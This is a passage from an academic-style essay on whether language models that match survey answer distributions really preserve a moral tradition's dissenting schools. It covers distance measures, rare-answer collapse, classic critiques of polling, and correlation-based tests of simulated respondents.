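| Reject divorce teaching only | 0% | 50% |
| Accept both teachings | 50% | 0% |

The tradition in the first column has a group of reformers and a group that accepts every teaching. In the second column, every member rejects exactly one teaching. A model that simulated the second tradition would exactly match the first tradition's answer shares on both questions.

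More questions make the problem worse. If 10% dissent on each of ten questions, one small school may reject all ten teachings while everyone else accepts them all, or each person may reject exactly one. Both cases produce the same survey answer shares on all ten questions.

The arguments will probably differ as well. Reformers who reject both teachings may do so for a single reason, for example that the council that issued them had no authority. Members who reject only one teaching can't use that argument, because it would require them to reject the other too. A model that gets the overlap wrong may therefore omit the argument that connects a school's positions, even if each position appears in the right proportion.

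Real surveys leave similarly wide ranges. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) uses a 2019 Pew survey that asked people about credit-card debt and car loans. Given the share with each kind of debt, the share with both could have been anything from 0 to 40.6%, and was actually 28.0%. Wu and Xiao also estimated the overlap using the common assumption that the two debts were unrelated among people with investments and among people without them, which gave 21.2%. When they built simulated respondents from the probabilities of Jev, a commercial model for predicting decisions, 16.1% had both debts.

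Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, also point out that simulated respondents can match the answer shares on every question while giving combinations of answers that no real respondent gives. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses this fact to build a baseline, shuffling answers so that each question keeps its distribution but the links between questions disappear.

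### The cost of erasing a small school

A model can also score well on a single question while leaving out a small group. Suppose a question has three answers, chosen by 60%, 38% and 2% of a tradition. One model omits the smallest group's answer and adds its share to the second answer, giving 60%, 40% and 0%. Another model exaggerates the majority, giving 65%, 33% and 2%. The table compares the two errors, using base-2 logarithms.

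| Measure | 2% school erased | Majority moved from 60% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.010 bits | 0.002 bits |
| KL divergence from population to model | infinite | 0.008 bits |

Exaggerating the majority is two and a half times as bad as erasing the school by total variation, but the erasure is about five times as bad by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Total variation depends only on the share of answers that are misplaced. Jensen–Shannon and KL divergence also depend on proportional change, which is much larger for a fall from 2% to nothing than for a rise from 60% to 65%. The KL divergence from population to model is infinite whenever the model never gives an answer that some people chose. From model to population, the KL divergence for the erasure is only 0.030 bits.

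The choice of distance therefore determines which of these errors looks worse, and that choice is partly moral. Someone estimating the result of a vote would care more about the five points, while someone who wants to preserve a school of thought would care more about the 2%. Infinite KL divergence reflects the second concern, but it is hard to use because one missing answer makes the average over all questions infinite.

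If a model's total variation distance from the population on a question is d, it may have erased any answer that up to d of the population chose. A model that erased a 14% minority on every question and made no other error would average 0.14, close to the 0.142 that Grief-Albert and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.6. A single erasure is even harder to detect in an average, since erasing a 2% school on one question out of 100 adds only 0.0002.

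Training a model to match a distribution of answers can favour dropping the rare ones. *Sample What You Say* (2026) analyses a training objective that measures the total variation distance between a small batch of a model's answers and the target distribution. In one example, a single answer has 90% of the target and many rare answers share the other 10%. A model that always gives the common answer scores 0.1, where lower is better. A model that samples from the target distribution scores 0.1056 on average, because most of the rare answers don't appear in a small batch and the few that do are overrepresented. Training on this objective would therefore push a model that matches the target towards giving no rare answers.

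Percentages also don't show how a view became rare. A school may be small because its arguments failed or because the authorities expelled its teachers. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) warns that distributional pluralism can seem neutral while hiding the social processes that produced the distribution. A school reduced to 2% by persecution may still have arguments that a later generation wants to revive.

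### Measures of rare answers

Defenders of survey matching can reply that they should measure rare answers separately. Wu and colleagues do this with TailJSD. They remove the survey's most common answer from both the survey and the model's distribution, rescale the remaining shares in each to add up to one, and compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two.

In the three-answer example, removing the majority answer leaves the population split 95% to 5% between the other two. The model that erased the small school is split 100% to 0%, so its TailJSD is 0.160. The model that exaggerated the majority is split about 94% to 6%, and its TailJSD is 0.013. The ordinary Jensen–Shannon distances are 0.101 for the erasure and 0.045 for the exaggeration, so TailJSD makes the erasure stand out much more clearly.

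The researchers used it to study what they call majority-default collapse, where a model puts most of its probability on one answer although many people chose others. They tested three methods with Mistral-7B-Instruct on GlobalOpinionQA. On questions where no answer had more than 60% of a country's responses, TailJSD was 0.27 when the prompt named only the country, 0.30 for the earlier method that combines models trained on different communities' writing, and 0.24 for Demographic Pluralism. The ordinary distances put the methods in the same order. On questions with a larger majority, naming only the country was slightly worse than the earlier method overall (0.35 against 0.34) but better on the minority answers (0.24 against 0.26), which the overall distance alone would not have shown.

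TailJSD can also fail to detect lost dissent. A model that gave the three answers 96%, 3.8% and 0.2% of the time would have a TailJSD of zero, because the two minorities are still in the right proportion to each other, even though both have shrunk to a tenth of their size. It therefore has to be used with an overall distance. It is also no use for questions with two answers, like the one about lending. Once "forbid" is removed, "permit" makes up 100% of the remaining answers in the survey and in any model that ever gives that answer. Model C never gives it, so it has no remaining answers to rescale.

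A simpler check is to count the answers that a model never gives. Doudkin calls this failure "support collapse" and tested for it with survey questions that let people tick several options. In the three sets of questions where the simulated and real populations were comparable, no simulated respondent ticked 66 of the 128 options, counting each option separately for each model. Some of these options were common among real people. In the United States, 22.1% of respondents had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models produced no one who had. In Germany, 23% of respondents named immigration as an important issue, but two of three models produced no one who did.

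Researchers can check for options that no simulated respondent chose without any human data. The average error can miss these empty options, because one that 3% of people chose adds an error of only three points. When models instead stated a probability for each option, no option was empty. But the models overestimated the rarest third of options, so the average error for those options was 4.29 points larger than when models ticked their answers. Ticking therefore scored better on average error for the rarest options, even though it left some of them empty.

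An answer option can also be empty by chance. If a model gives an answer 2% of the time, a researcher who samples 30 replies has a 55% chance of never seeing it. The researcher would need about 150 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Measures like these support a narrower version of the third premise: a model that matches the survey and passes the checks has kept the minority positions the survey lists. This is useful to know because a model that never gives an answer can't defend it in those replies. But model B also passes, because it gives the answer "permit" exactly as often as it should.

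### Mismatch as a warning sign

A more cautious defender could claim only that a mismatch is a reason to look closer, and not that a match shows anything about arguments. If none of a model's hundred replies is "permit", someone should check whether it can produce the permitters' arguments.

The lending case doesn't refute this weaker claim. Model C would trigger the warning, but a researcher who read its open answers would find the three arguments, so the false alarm would only take some reading time. The warning may also point to a real problem with model C, because many users ask short questions and accept the first answer. If every reply is "forbid", those users won't learn that some in the tradition permit the practice unless they ask.

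A mismatch is more worrying if models with lopsided survey answers also tend to leave minority views out of open answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues think that both happen in models trained as assistants, and cite work in which such models underrepresented the range of human views on open questions. If the two failures usually occur together, survey matching is a useful and quick first test. But a match doesn't show that a model's open answers preserve minority views. Model B's survey answers match, so a researcher who read open answers only after a mismatch would never find out what it says on the permitters' behalf.

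## What closed survey questions record and leave out

Treating matched shares as evidence of retained dissent also assumes that the survey recorded the tradition's disagreement. Social scientists have argued since the 1940s about what poll percentages measure. They were concerned with politics, so some of their objections apply to moral traditions better than others.

### Organised opinion

In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948), the sociologist Herbert Blumer complained that pollsters treat society as a collection of separate, equal individuals. In his view, opinion forms mostly through groups such as labour unions and farmers' organisations, whose leaders speak for the members and put pressure on officials. A poll doesn't show whether a respondent is an archbishop or an itinerant labourer, has a following, belongs to an active group or intends to do anything. Blumer accepted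 polls for predicting elections and toothpaste sales, because voters and shoppers do act as separate individuals.

In the invented lending dispute, the 30% who answered "permit" could be a school with its own teachers and books, or people who have never met anyone who agrees with them. The survey would record 30% in both cases, although a school is much more likely to have worked out replies to the majority.

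Blumer's own approach, though, would hardly register a dissenter whom nobody powerful listens to, while a survey at least counts that person once. He suggested starting with the people who make decisions and tracing back the views that reach them, and he observed that how much those views count depends on their backing.

### Answers with no settled view behind them

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their positions.

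Converse explained the pattern with a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If that held for the typical question, six people in 20 would have a settled view and 14 would be guessing. Seven of the guessers would pick the same side twice by luck, so 13 of the 20 would give the same answer both times.

Converse tested the model on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. Those who didn't switch include both people with settled opinions and people who happened to guess the same side twice, and the model predicts a correlation of 0.47 for this group. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. Converse had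 picked this question because it seemed most likely to fit the model, and the other questions fitted less well.

Guessing matters for dissent because it can produce a minority out of nothing. Two very different traditions could give the same answers about lending:

| | Settled on "forbid" | Settled on "permit" | Guessing | Survey result (forbid / permit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real disagreement | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% / 30% |
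| No settled dissenters | 40% | 0% | 60% | 70% / 30% |

In the second tradition, half of the guessers say "permit", and possibly none of them could give an argument for it. A model that matched the survey would be reproducing random guesses. A second round of interviews would distinguish the two traditions, because 30% of the second tradition's members would change their answers and nobody in the first would, but the surveys researchers use to test language models usually report only one round.

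Converse checked whether bad questions explained the unstable answers by finding people who had raised a particular controversy unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the closed question on that controversy were much more stable, so the question worked for people who cared about it. Later researchers still blamed much of the instability on measurement error. Others proposed that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind. If they are right, a member drawn to both sides on lending holds more dissent than either answer shows.

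It is also unclear how far the finding extends to moral questions. The most stable policy answers in Converse's data concerned school desegregation and fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, where respondents could easily see which group was affected. Believers have probably thought more about divorce than about the legal status of a commercial loan, so guessing is likely to be a bigger problem in questions about technical rulings.

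### Questions and options that someone else chose

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu rejected three assumptions he saw in opinion polls: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

Bourdieu drew his evidence on the choice of questions from the files of French polling institutes. The institutes had asked more than 200 questions about education since the protests of May 1968, but fewer than 20 between 1960 and 1963. They often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools and very rarely whether the curriculum or teaching methods should change. He concluded that the polls followed the concerns of people in power. A survey commissioned by a religious authority could have the same bias and might include no question about dissenters' complaints against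 the authority itself.

Even when a question is good, its answer options can misrepresent people's views. A member who thinks the ban on interest protects only poor borrowers wants to forbid interest on loans to the poor and permit it on other loans. If the only options are "forbid" and "permit", either answer misreports that view. People who know a subject well also see more positions in it. Bourdieu found that a far-left student activist could distinguish 45 tendencies to the left of a small French socialist party, while a middle manager saw none.

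Survey results can also leave out people who don't answer. Bourdieu imagined a poll on a government in which 20% approve, 50% disapprove and 30% give no reply. If the pollster drops the non-replies, approval rises to 29% and disapproval to 71%. Researchers who compare models with surveys often drop non-replies too, and Santurkar and colleagues also removed the model's option to refuse. This can discard useful evidence, because Bourdieu noticed that non-replies increase when a question exposes a contradiction for a particular group, for example when pollsters asked Communist voters about Czechoslovakia, which the Soviet Union had invaded in 1968. Members who can neither endorse their tradition's position nor bring themselves to reject it may be close to dissent.

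Bourdieu thought a better poll would ask people to place themselves among positions that organised groups had already taken. For a moral tradition, the options could be the rulings of its different schools, with their reasons. People's answers would then record much more than "permit", but would still leave out any position that nobody had yet formulated.

### Hidden dissent

Some people have a settled view but don't admit it. Bourdieu described an experiment in which ten people judged two pieces of metal that were the same length. The experimenters then privately told nine of them to say that the lengths differed. When all ten answered again, the tenth said that the pieces had seemed equal at first but no longer did. Bourdieu told this as an anecdote in a lecture, without any figures, so it illustrates the pressure to conform but doesn't show how common that pressure is.

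The economist Timur Kuran calls misstating one's view under social pressure "preference falsification." The pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence," in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view seem even rarer and leads more of them to fall silent.

Confidential surveys are one of the better ways to find dissenters who hide their views, because frightened people need to be able to answer alone. Bourdieu objected to this isolation, arguing that real opinions form in conversation and conflict. The survey only helps if respondents trust that their answers will stay confidential. Suppose 45% of the tradition's members favour permitting interest and a third of them don't dare say so. The survey will show 30%, and a model that matches it will understate support by the same 15 points.

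### Critics without a share

Surveys record only the views of living people, so they leave out dissenters such as Amos and the Cārvāka philosophers. That suits the purpose of polling, which is to describe a present population, but it leaves a serious gap in a test of whether a model has preserved a tradition's dissent, because much of that dissent comes from people who are dead.

Closed surveys also lose information by counting every member equally. A scholar who has spent decades on the law of lending gets one response, as does a member who has never thought about it. That is fair in a vote, but the scholar may know every argument on both sides, and the survey records only the answer they chose.

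American abolitionism shows that an argument can be important even when few people hold it. Converse calculated that the American Anti-Slavery Society's 200,000 members made up between 3% and 4% of adults outside the South in 1840. He suspected that many other northerners were only dimly aware of the controversy. A student who went through caches of letters from the 1850s and 1860s, kept by old families in a small Ohio community, found no mention of abolition. Converse admitted that evidence about what ordinary people thought at the time is circumstantial. If he was right, a survey in 1840 would have recorded one of the most important moral arguments in American history as a few percent of responses, mixed with answers from people who had barely heard of it.

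Surveying specialists, as the PhilPapers survey does with professional philosophers, addresses part of the problem because specialists are less likely to guess and can handle finer distinctions. However, they may differ from ordinary members, who in Walzer's view have a say in what a shared morality means. Closed questions also record only the specialists' conclusions, so a survey has to ask for their reasons separately.

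### Argument repertoire

*Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality* (Cappella, Price and Nir, 2002) introduced a score that counts the relevant reasons someone gives for their own opinion and the relevant reasons they think people on the other side might have.

In the procedure that Deliberative Democracy Institute's *Argument repertoire* describes, respondents first said how favourable they were towards each of the two main American parties. They then wrote why they felt that way and why other people might feel the opposite. Each relevant reason earned one point. A reason was relevant if people acknowledged it as plausible in public debate, so knowing some Republicans didn't count. The researchers ignored whether a reason was true, whether the respondent had evidence for it and whether the reasons fitted together. Someone who favoured the Republicans because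 their policies helped the poor over the rich would get the point, partly because that person might believe that wealth trickles down.

Cappella and colleagues found that people with higher scores were more likely to join and contribute to online discussions during the 2000 presidential campaign. *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?* (Price, Cappella and Nir, 2002) used a survey of 1,684 Americans from February and March 2000 and found that exposure to disagreement helped people think of reasons, particularly reasons why others might disagree with them.

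A member of the lending tradition who ticks "forbid" can therefore help preserve the dissent too. If that member can state all three of the permitters' arguments, they earn three points on argument repertoire, while the survey records only one more vote for the majority. The score also distinguishes the two traditions in the table above, since people who guess "permit" would usually have few reasons to offer.

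This scoring method would need changes before it could measure internal dissent. Model B, which defends every "permit" answer with freedom of contract, would earn a point because that reason is plausible in public debate. Scorers would have to check relevance against the tradition's own premises. They would also have to be careful with new arguments, because an argument that nobody has acknowledged yet fails the relevance test, however well its author draws on shared beliefs.

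### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measured how closely a group's conclusions follow its members' reasons. For their Deliberative Reason Index, participants rate 20 to 40 considerations, which are statements of fact, belief or value about an issue, and then rank a short list of policy options.

For every pair of participants, the researchers compute the correlation between their ratings, c, and the correlation between their rankings, p. If the pair share a way of reasoning about the issue, the two correlations should be similar. The distance from perfect consistency is

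d = |c − p| / √2

| Pair | Agreement on considerations (c) | Agreement on options (p) | Distance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Disagree on both | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Agree on considerations only | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.71 |

The researchers combine the distances into a score for each person and then for the group, and smaller distances give a higher score. A group that reasons well can therefore remain divided, as long as people who want different policies also differ on the considerations behind them.

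A citizens' jury in Australia discussed what to do with a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The 12 jurors already agreed on many considerations, but their preferred options didn't reflect this, which Niemeyer and colleagues blame on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. The jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied, and participation raised them by 0.113 on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. In a Swedish study, scores improved in the two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the survey, so repeating the questions is unlikely to explain the gains.

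These results show that the link between people's reasons and their conclusions can change a great deal, and that researchers can measure this change even though the share of people choosing each option would not reveal it. But the index doesn't measure whether dissent is present. A group in complete agreement has a distance of zero for every pair. In one forum, the group's score improved after the most committed climate sceptics left, having realised that their views would not prevail. A researcher using the index to check whether dissent had been retained would have mistaken their departure for an improvement.

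The considerations also come from a fixed list. The researchers draw them from real debates, which helps, but participants can't add their own. The same limit applies to language models in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), which gives model agents the same kind of survey before and after they deliberate and tells them to reply only with ratings and rankings. A model can therefore endorse a minority consideration in the test without having to produce one.

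### Models and closed questions

Language models can also answer without a settled view. Repeating a question with the options in a different order tests for this, as Converse's second interview did. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) scores models this way on dilemmas about whom to save. The score is 1 for a model that makes the same choice in both orders and 0 for one that always picks option A, regardless of its content.

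A model that always picks option A can match survey results well. If a researcher randomises the order of "forbid" and "permit", the model will give each answer half the time. Its total variation distance from the lending survey is then 0.20, compared with 0.30 for a model that responds to the question's content and always answers "forbid". On a question that divides the population evenly, the model that always picks A would match perfectly. Randomising the order removes position bias from the average, but it can also make a model that ignores the question look like a divided population. Researchers therefore also need to report how often a model gives the same answer when the order is reversed.

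The order in which a model reasons and decides also affects its answers. In the same work, models that reasoned before deciding saved the group over the individual more often than models that decided first and explained afterwards. Neither order is obviously right for a comparison with people, who may or may not think before ticking a box. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) tests stability in another way. It gives DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2, Command R and Mistral the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online political questionnaire, and measures how often an added argument moves their answers towards the position it supports. A shift needs careful interpretation, because changing an answer after a good argument is reasonable, while giving way to any argument suggests that the first answer had little basis.

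Models' closed answers also poorly predict what they write at length. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values implied by models' short choices in everyday moral dilemmas with the values in their longer answers, which had to contain five or ten arguments. The correlations were low, though higher for models with additional training on values, and they changed with the number of arguments. Some of this gap is expected, because a model favours one side when it chooses but can include several in a list of ten arguments. The result is still evidence against using a model's choices to predict which arguments it will give.

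Researchers can instead ask questions without answer options. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models to describe a solution to climate change in a sentence. They used each of 64 wordings 50 times with each model, which produced 92,800 answers, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics to see which become rarer when developers train a base model into an assistant. They argue that tests of a model's stance can identify its leaning but miss the range of ideas it brings up, and they found that a model specialised in climate questions helped to preserve a broader range. They also cite Wright and colleagues, who found that the answers of 27 models contained a narrower set of claims than basic web searches.

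A model that never mentions a solution unprompted could still pass a closed test that lists it, so open questions can reveal losses that survey matching misses. But sorting open answers by topic can miss differences in argument. Two models might both propose a carbon tax, one because polluters should pay for the harm they cause and the other because it raises money. A person or another model also has to interpret the answers. When Peter and colleagues checked their automatic sorting by hand, it had put 89% of the test items under the right topic.

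## How views on different questions hang together

A person's reason for one moral position often affects their views on other questions. In the invented lending tradition, a member who thinks the ban on interest exists to protect the poor can permit commercial loans, and also has grounds to cancel the debts of people who can't pay. A member who permits interest because lenders deserve compensation for lost profit would probably want those debts enforced. Both answer "permit" on the lending question, and we can tell that they belong to different schools only from their answers about debt relief.

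A dissenting school is usually a pattern of positions across several questions. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Tastes without distinction* that a musical preference gets much of its social meaning from the other preferences that go with it. Converse called the links between a person's opinions "constraint" and thought they were much stronger among political elites than among ordinary voters. The share of people who give each answer to a single question doesn't show these links, so some researchers now test them directly.

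### Correlations between questions

Correlation measures how closely two sets of answers go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that shares p and q of a tradition dissent on two yes-or-no questions, and a share b dissents on both. The correlation is

r = (b − pq) / √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]

The top of the fraction compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected if the two opinions were unrelated. If half the members reject the teaching on lending and half reject the teaching on divorce, r is 0 when 25% reject both, 0.6 when 40% do, and 1 when the same people reject both.

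A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of questions, so 100 questions give 4,950 correlations. To compare a model with a population, researchers compute a matrix for each and then correlate the two sets of numbers. A result near 1 means that the questions that go together in the population also go together in the model. It doesn't measure differences in overall strength, so a model whose correlations were all half as strong as the population's would still score 1. Researchers therefore often also report the root mean square error, which is the typical size of the difference between corresponding correlations.

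Professional philosophy offers an example of linked positions. For the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers for their views on 100 questions. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, report correlations of about 0.52 between physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and atheism, and about 0.62 between physicalism and naturalism. Someone who doubts that anything exists beyond the natural world has a reason to hold all three views. But philosophers' opinions don't fall along a single left-to-right scale. The survey is a useful reference for a model because it records both the positions and which of them tend to go together.

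### Ten groups and one small model

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small model from 2024, answer like a particular group. The first is persona prompting, which uses descriptions such as "a person born and raised in the Federal Republic of Germany". The second, OpinionGPT, adds a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each group, trained on posts from a Reddit forum such as AskAGerman or AskConservatives.

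The researchers simulated men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. They asked each version of the model 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times, then compared the answers with those of the matching human groups. They left 18 questions out of the correlations because their answer options have no order and so no meaningful average. They also repeated the analysis with the questions grouped into 12 topics.

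| | Distance from human answer shares (lower is better) | Match with human correlations, by question | Match with human correlations, by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned adapters | 0.198 | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Shuffled human data | – | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human data against the other | – | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The adapters matched people's answer shares more closely than the personas did, both on average and for eight of the ten groups. The personas tended to settle on one stereotyped reply. The liberal persona gave the same answer every time on 17 questions, compared with 6 for the liberal adapter. Yet the personas came closer to the human pattern of correlations. The researchers suggest that separately trained adapters may diverge from one another, while the personas all draw on one shared model. Both methods were still much closer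 to shuffled data than to real people. The adapters did slightly better on the strength of the question-level links, with a root mean square error of 0.638 against 0.679.

An early version of *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, from January 2026, reported much higher figures. By question, the adapters scored 0.594 and the personas 0.625. By topic, the adapters scored 0.449 and the personas 0.362. The version published in July describes the same method and does not explain the change. The personas scored higher by question in both versions, but the adapters scored higher by topic only in the January version, so the ranking of the two methods deserves little weight.

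A deeper limitation is that these correlations compare the average answers of ten groups. They show whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, but individuals can follow a different pattern. For example, the share of a tradition's members who reject its teaching on lending could rise from 10% in the strictest region to 50% in the most liberal, and the share who reject its teaching on divorce could match it in every region, with nobody rejecting both. The regional averages would correlate perfectly, even though everyone who rejects one teaching accepts the other.

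A model that matched every group's answer shares exactly would therefore also get these correlations exactly right, so the experiment can't show that the correlations fail when the groups' shares are correct. It supports the weaker conclusion that, of two imperfect models, the one with more accurate answer shares may have less accurate correlations. Even this rests on a single model, whose average answers moved by about a fifth of the scale when the order of the options was reversed. The researchers used each order half the time to reduce this effect.

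### Comparing whole respondents

Kumagae and Kaneko simulate complete respondents rather than group averages. Each simulated person answers 100 questions one at a time, with up to three of their own earlier answers in the prompt. The researchers then find the most similar simulated person for every real respondent and measure the distance between the two. They take the distance within which 95% of real respondents have a match and divide it by the same distance calculated among real people. A score of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores mean real people are farther from their nearest simulated match.

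On American data from the World Values Survey, six models, including gpt-5.4-nano and Llama-3.3-70B, scored between 1.199 and 1.275, where lower is better. Drawing each answer at random from the real answer shares, independently of the other answers, scored 1.158. A statistical method that also reproduced the links between pairs of questions scored 1.041. These two baselines had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were scored against, but it is striking that the models did worse than independent random draws.

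Some of the models' errors come from misjudging what share of people give each answer. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted each question's simulated answers to match the real shares, the models' scores improved to between 1.126 and 1.150. That was still only slightly better than random draws and well short of the method that used the real links between answers. The same happened on an American election survey. These results are the clearest evidence that a model can match the real shares and still combine answers wrongly. Stronger models, more reasoning and a full record of earlier answers sometimes helped, but no setting beat the method that used the real links.

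The models also failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B's simulated people stayed close to typical respondents and left unusual ones without a good match, so a simulation of a tradition could omit its critics. On the election survey, gpt-5.4-nano more often produced people unlike any real respondent, so a simulation could include critics who never existed.

Because this measure ignores the worst-matched 5% of respondents, a very small school, such as one with 4% of the members, could disappear with little effect on the score.

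### Simulated philosophers

Shi and Haupt tested seven models on 277 philosophers, whose profiles and recorded views they collected from a public website. They gave each model a philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, then asked for that person's positions on the PhilPapers questions. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 4B, and Llama 3.1 8B with and without extra training.

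Real philosophers disagreed with one another more than the simulated ones did. On a scale from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", the average variance of their answers to a question was 0.062, which is 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' averages. Those ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 10 questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher. The set-up probably contributed to the gap, because Shi and Haupt turned off the randomness in the models' word choice. Two philosophers with identical profiles would then normally get identical answers, while real colleagues with similar careers often disagree.

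The simulated views were also too tightly linked. Principal component analysis finds the main dimensions along which answers vary together. The six largest dimensions accounted for 22.4% of the variation among real philosophers and 28.0% to 33.5% in the models' answers. The largest human dimension combined questions about logic, metaphysics and the mind. GPT-4o's largest dimension mostly combined questions about consciousness and the mind, which suggests that it grouped questions by subject more than philosophers do. Shi and Haupt also compared the correlation matrices pair by pair. The models' match with the human pattern ranged from 0.041 to 0.156, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest.

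Some of the excess came from stereotypes about specialists. In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in the philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with the biological view of personal identity, roughly the view that a person is a living organism. Among the 277 real philosophers, the strongest correlation between any background feature and any position was 0.57. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the models' answers the gap was 68.9 points.

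Some strong links between views are real patterns rather than stereotypes. In the 2020 survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted theism, a far higher share than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this link with a correlation of 0.88. But a correlation that high leaves little room for the specialists who don't accept theism. A tradition's internal critics are often in a similar position. They know its texts well but reject a conclusion that most others with the same knowledge accept. A model that infers people's conclusions from their specialism will tend to leave such critics out.

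However, 80.9% of the possible human answers are missing because philosophers skipped many questions, and each person answered about 19 on average. If those answers were spread evenly, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in a typical pair. A correlation from ten people is very unstable, so even a perfect model could score well below 1 against a matrix of such correlations. Comparing one half of the philosophers with the other would help show how much of the mismatch is noise. Some specialisms had fewer than five members, so Shi and Haupt also checked their results against the full 2020 survey. The finding about variance is more secure because it uses only one question at a time.

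That finding also means that the answer shares were wrong. The models therefore got both the shares and the links wrong, so these results can't show what happens to the links when the shares are right.

Fine-tuning can improve the links between answers while making the distribution of answers worse, or do the reverse. Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 examples to prefer a philosopher's actual position to its opposite. The mix of weak, moderate and strong correlations became much more like the human one, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them falling from 0.155 to 0.062. That measure doesn't depend on which questions are strongly linked, and the pair-by-pair match improved only from 0.064 to 0.083. The variance of answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and the model gave all the philosophers the same answer on 15 questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, fine-tuning reproduced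 answer shares better than persona prompting did, but reproduced the links between answers worse. Progress on the distribution of answers is therefore poor evidence of progress on the links between them, and vice versa.

### Differences between groups

Models can also understate the moral differences between populations. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked gpt-4o-mini to rate how justifiable various actions are from 1 to 10, using the languages of each country's survey. They then measured how far apart each pair of countries was across all the actions, in both the survey data and the model's answers.

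Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries were closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Distances between countries within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The pattern depended on the subject. The model condemned bribery and cheating on taxes almost equally in every language, and its judgements on matters such as abortion and divorce clustered in the range typical of Western countries. On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's did.

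This could matter for a religion with members on several continents, because some of its disagreements may be between regions. But national averages give no information about dissenters within a country. Language was also the model's only information about which country a survey came from, so it couldn't distinguish two countries surveyed in the same language.

When a prompt describes a person, models can exaggerate group differences instead. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 simulate the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans from their age, race, sex, education, income and place of residence. The simulated people liked too many genres, the correlations among their tastes were wrong, and the differences by race and gender were stereotyped and exaggerated. Shi and Haupt similarly think that models treat labels in a profile as strong clues to a stereotyped position.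 If so, how much simulated groups differ may depend as much on what the prompt mentions as on what the model has learned about those groups.

### What correlations add and miss

Correlations improve on separate answer shares. They can reveal that a model has spread a school's positions among people who would never hold them together, or has given everyone with a certain background the same views. They are also probably harder for a model to reproduce from memory, since published reports give percentages for single questions far more often than correlations between questions.

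But correlations cover only two questions at a time. Suppose a tradition has three disputed teachings, and every member rejects either none of them or exactly two, with all four combinations equally common. Half the members reject each teaching, and every correlation is zero. In a second tradition, half the members also reject each teaching, but their opinions on the three are independent. The shares and correlations are the same as in the first tradition, but one member in eight rejects all three teachings, while nobody in the first does. A researcher who looked only at shares and correlations could not tell whether a tradition had members who rejected all three.

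Small schools also have little effect on correlations. Suppose that 2% of a tradition belong to a school that rejects both of two teachings, while 30% of the remaining members reject each one, independently of the other. The school raises the correlation between the two questions from 0 to 0.04. A model could omit the school completely and still reproduce the correlation matrix almost perfectly.

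Even a perfect matrix would leave out people's reasons for their positions. A model could correctly link the reformers' positions on lending and divorce but, like model B, defend them by appealing to freedom of contract instead of using the reformers' own argument about the council's authority. Two positions can also go together for reasons that have little to do with argument, such as a shared upbringing or loyalty to the same teacher.

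The PhilPapers survey includes a question about arguments for the existence of God, with options such as the cosmological, design and ontological arguments. The philosophers in Shi and Haupt's sample disagreed on it more than on any other question, and the models' predictions for it were among the least accurate. Even a correct prediction would show only that a model had picked the name of an argument from a list, not that it could state the argument or answer an objection to it.

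## The reasons behind a verdict

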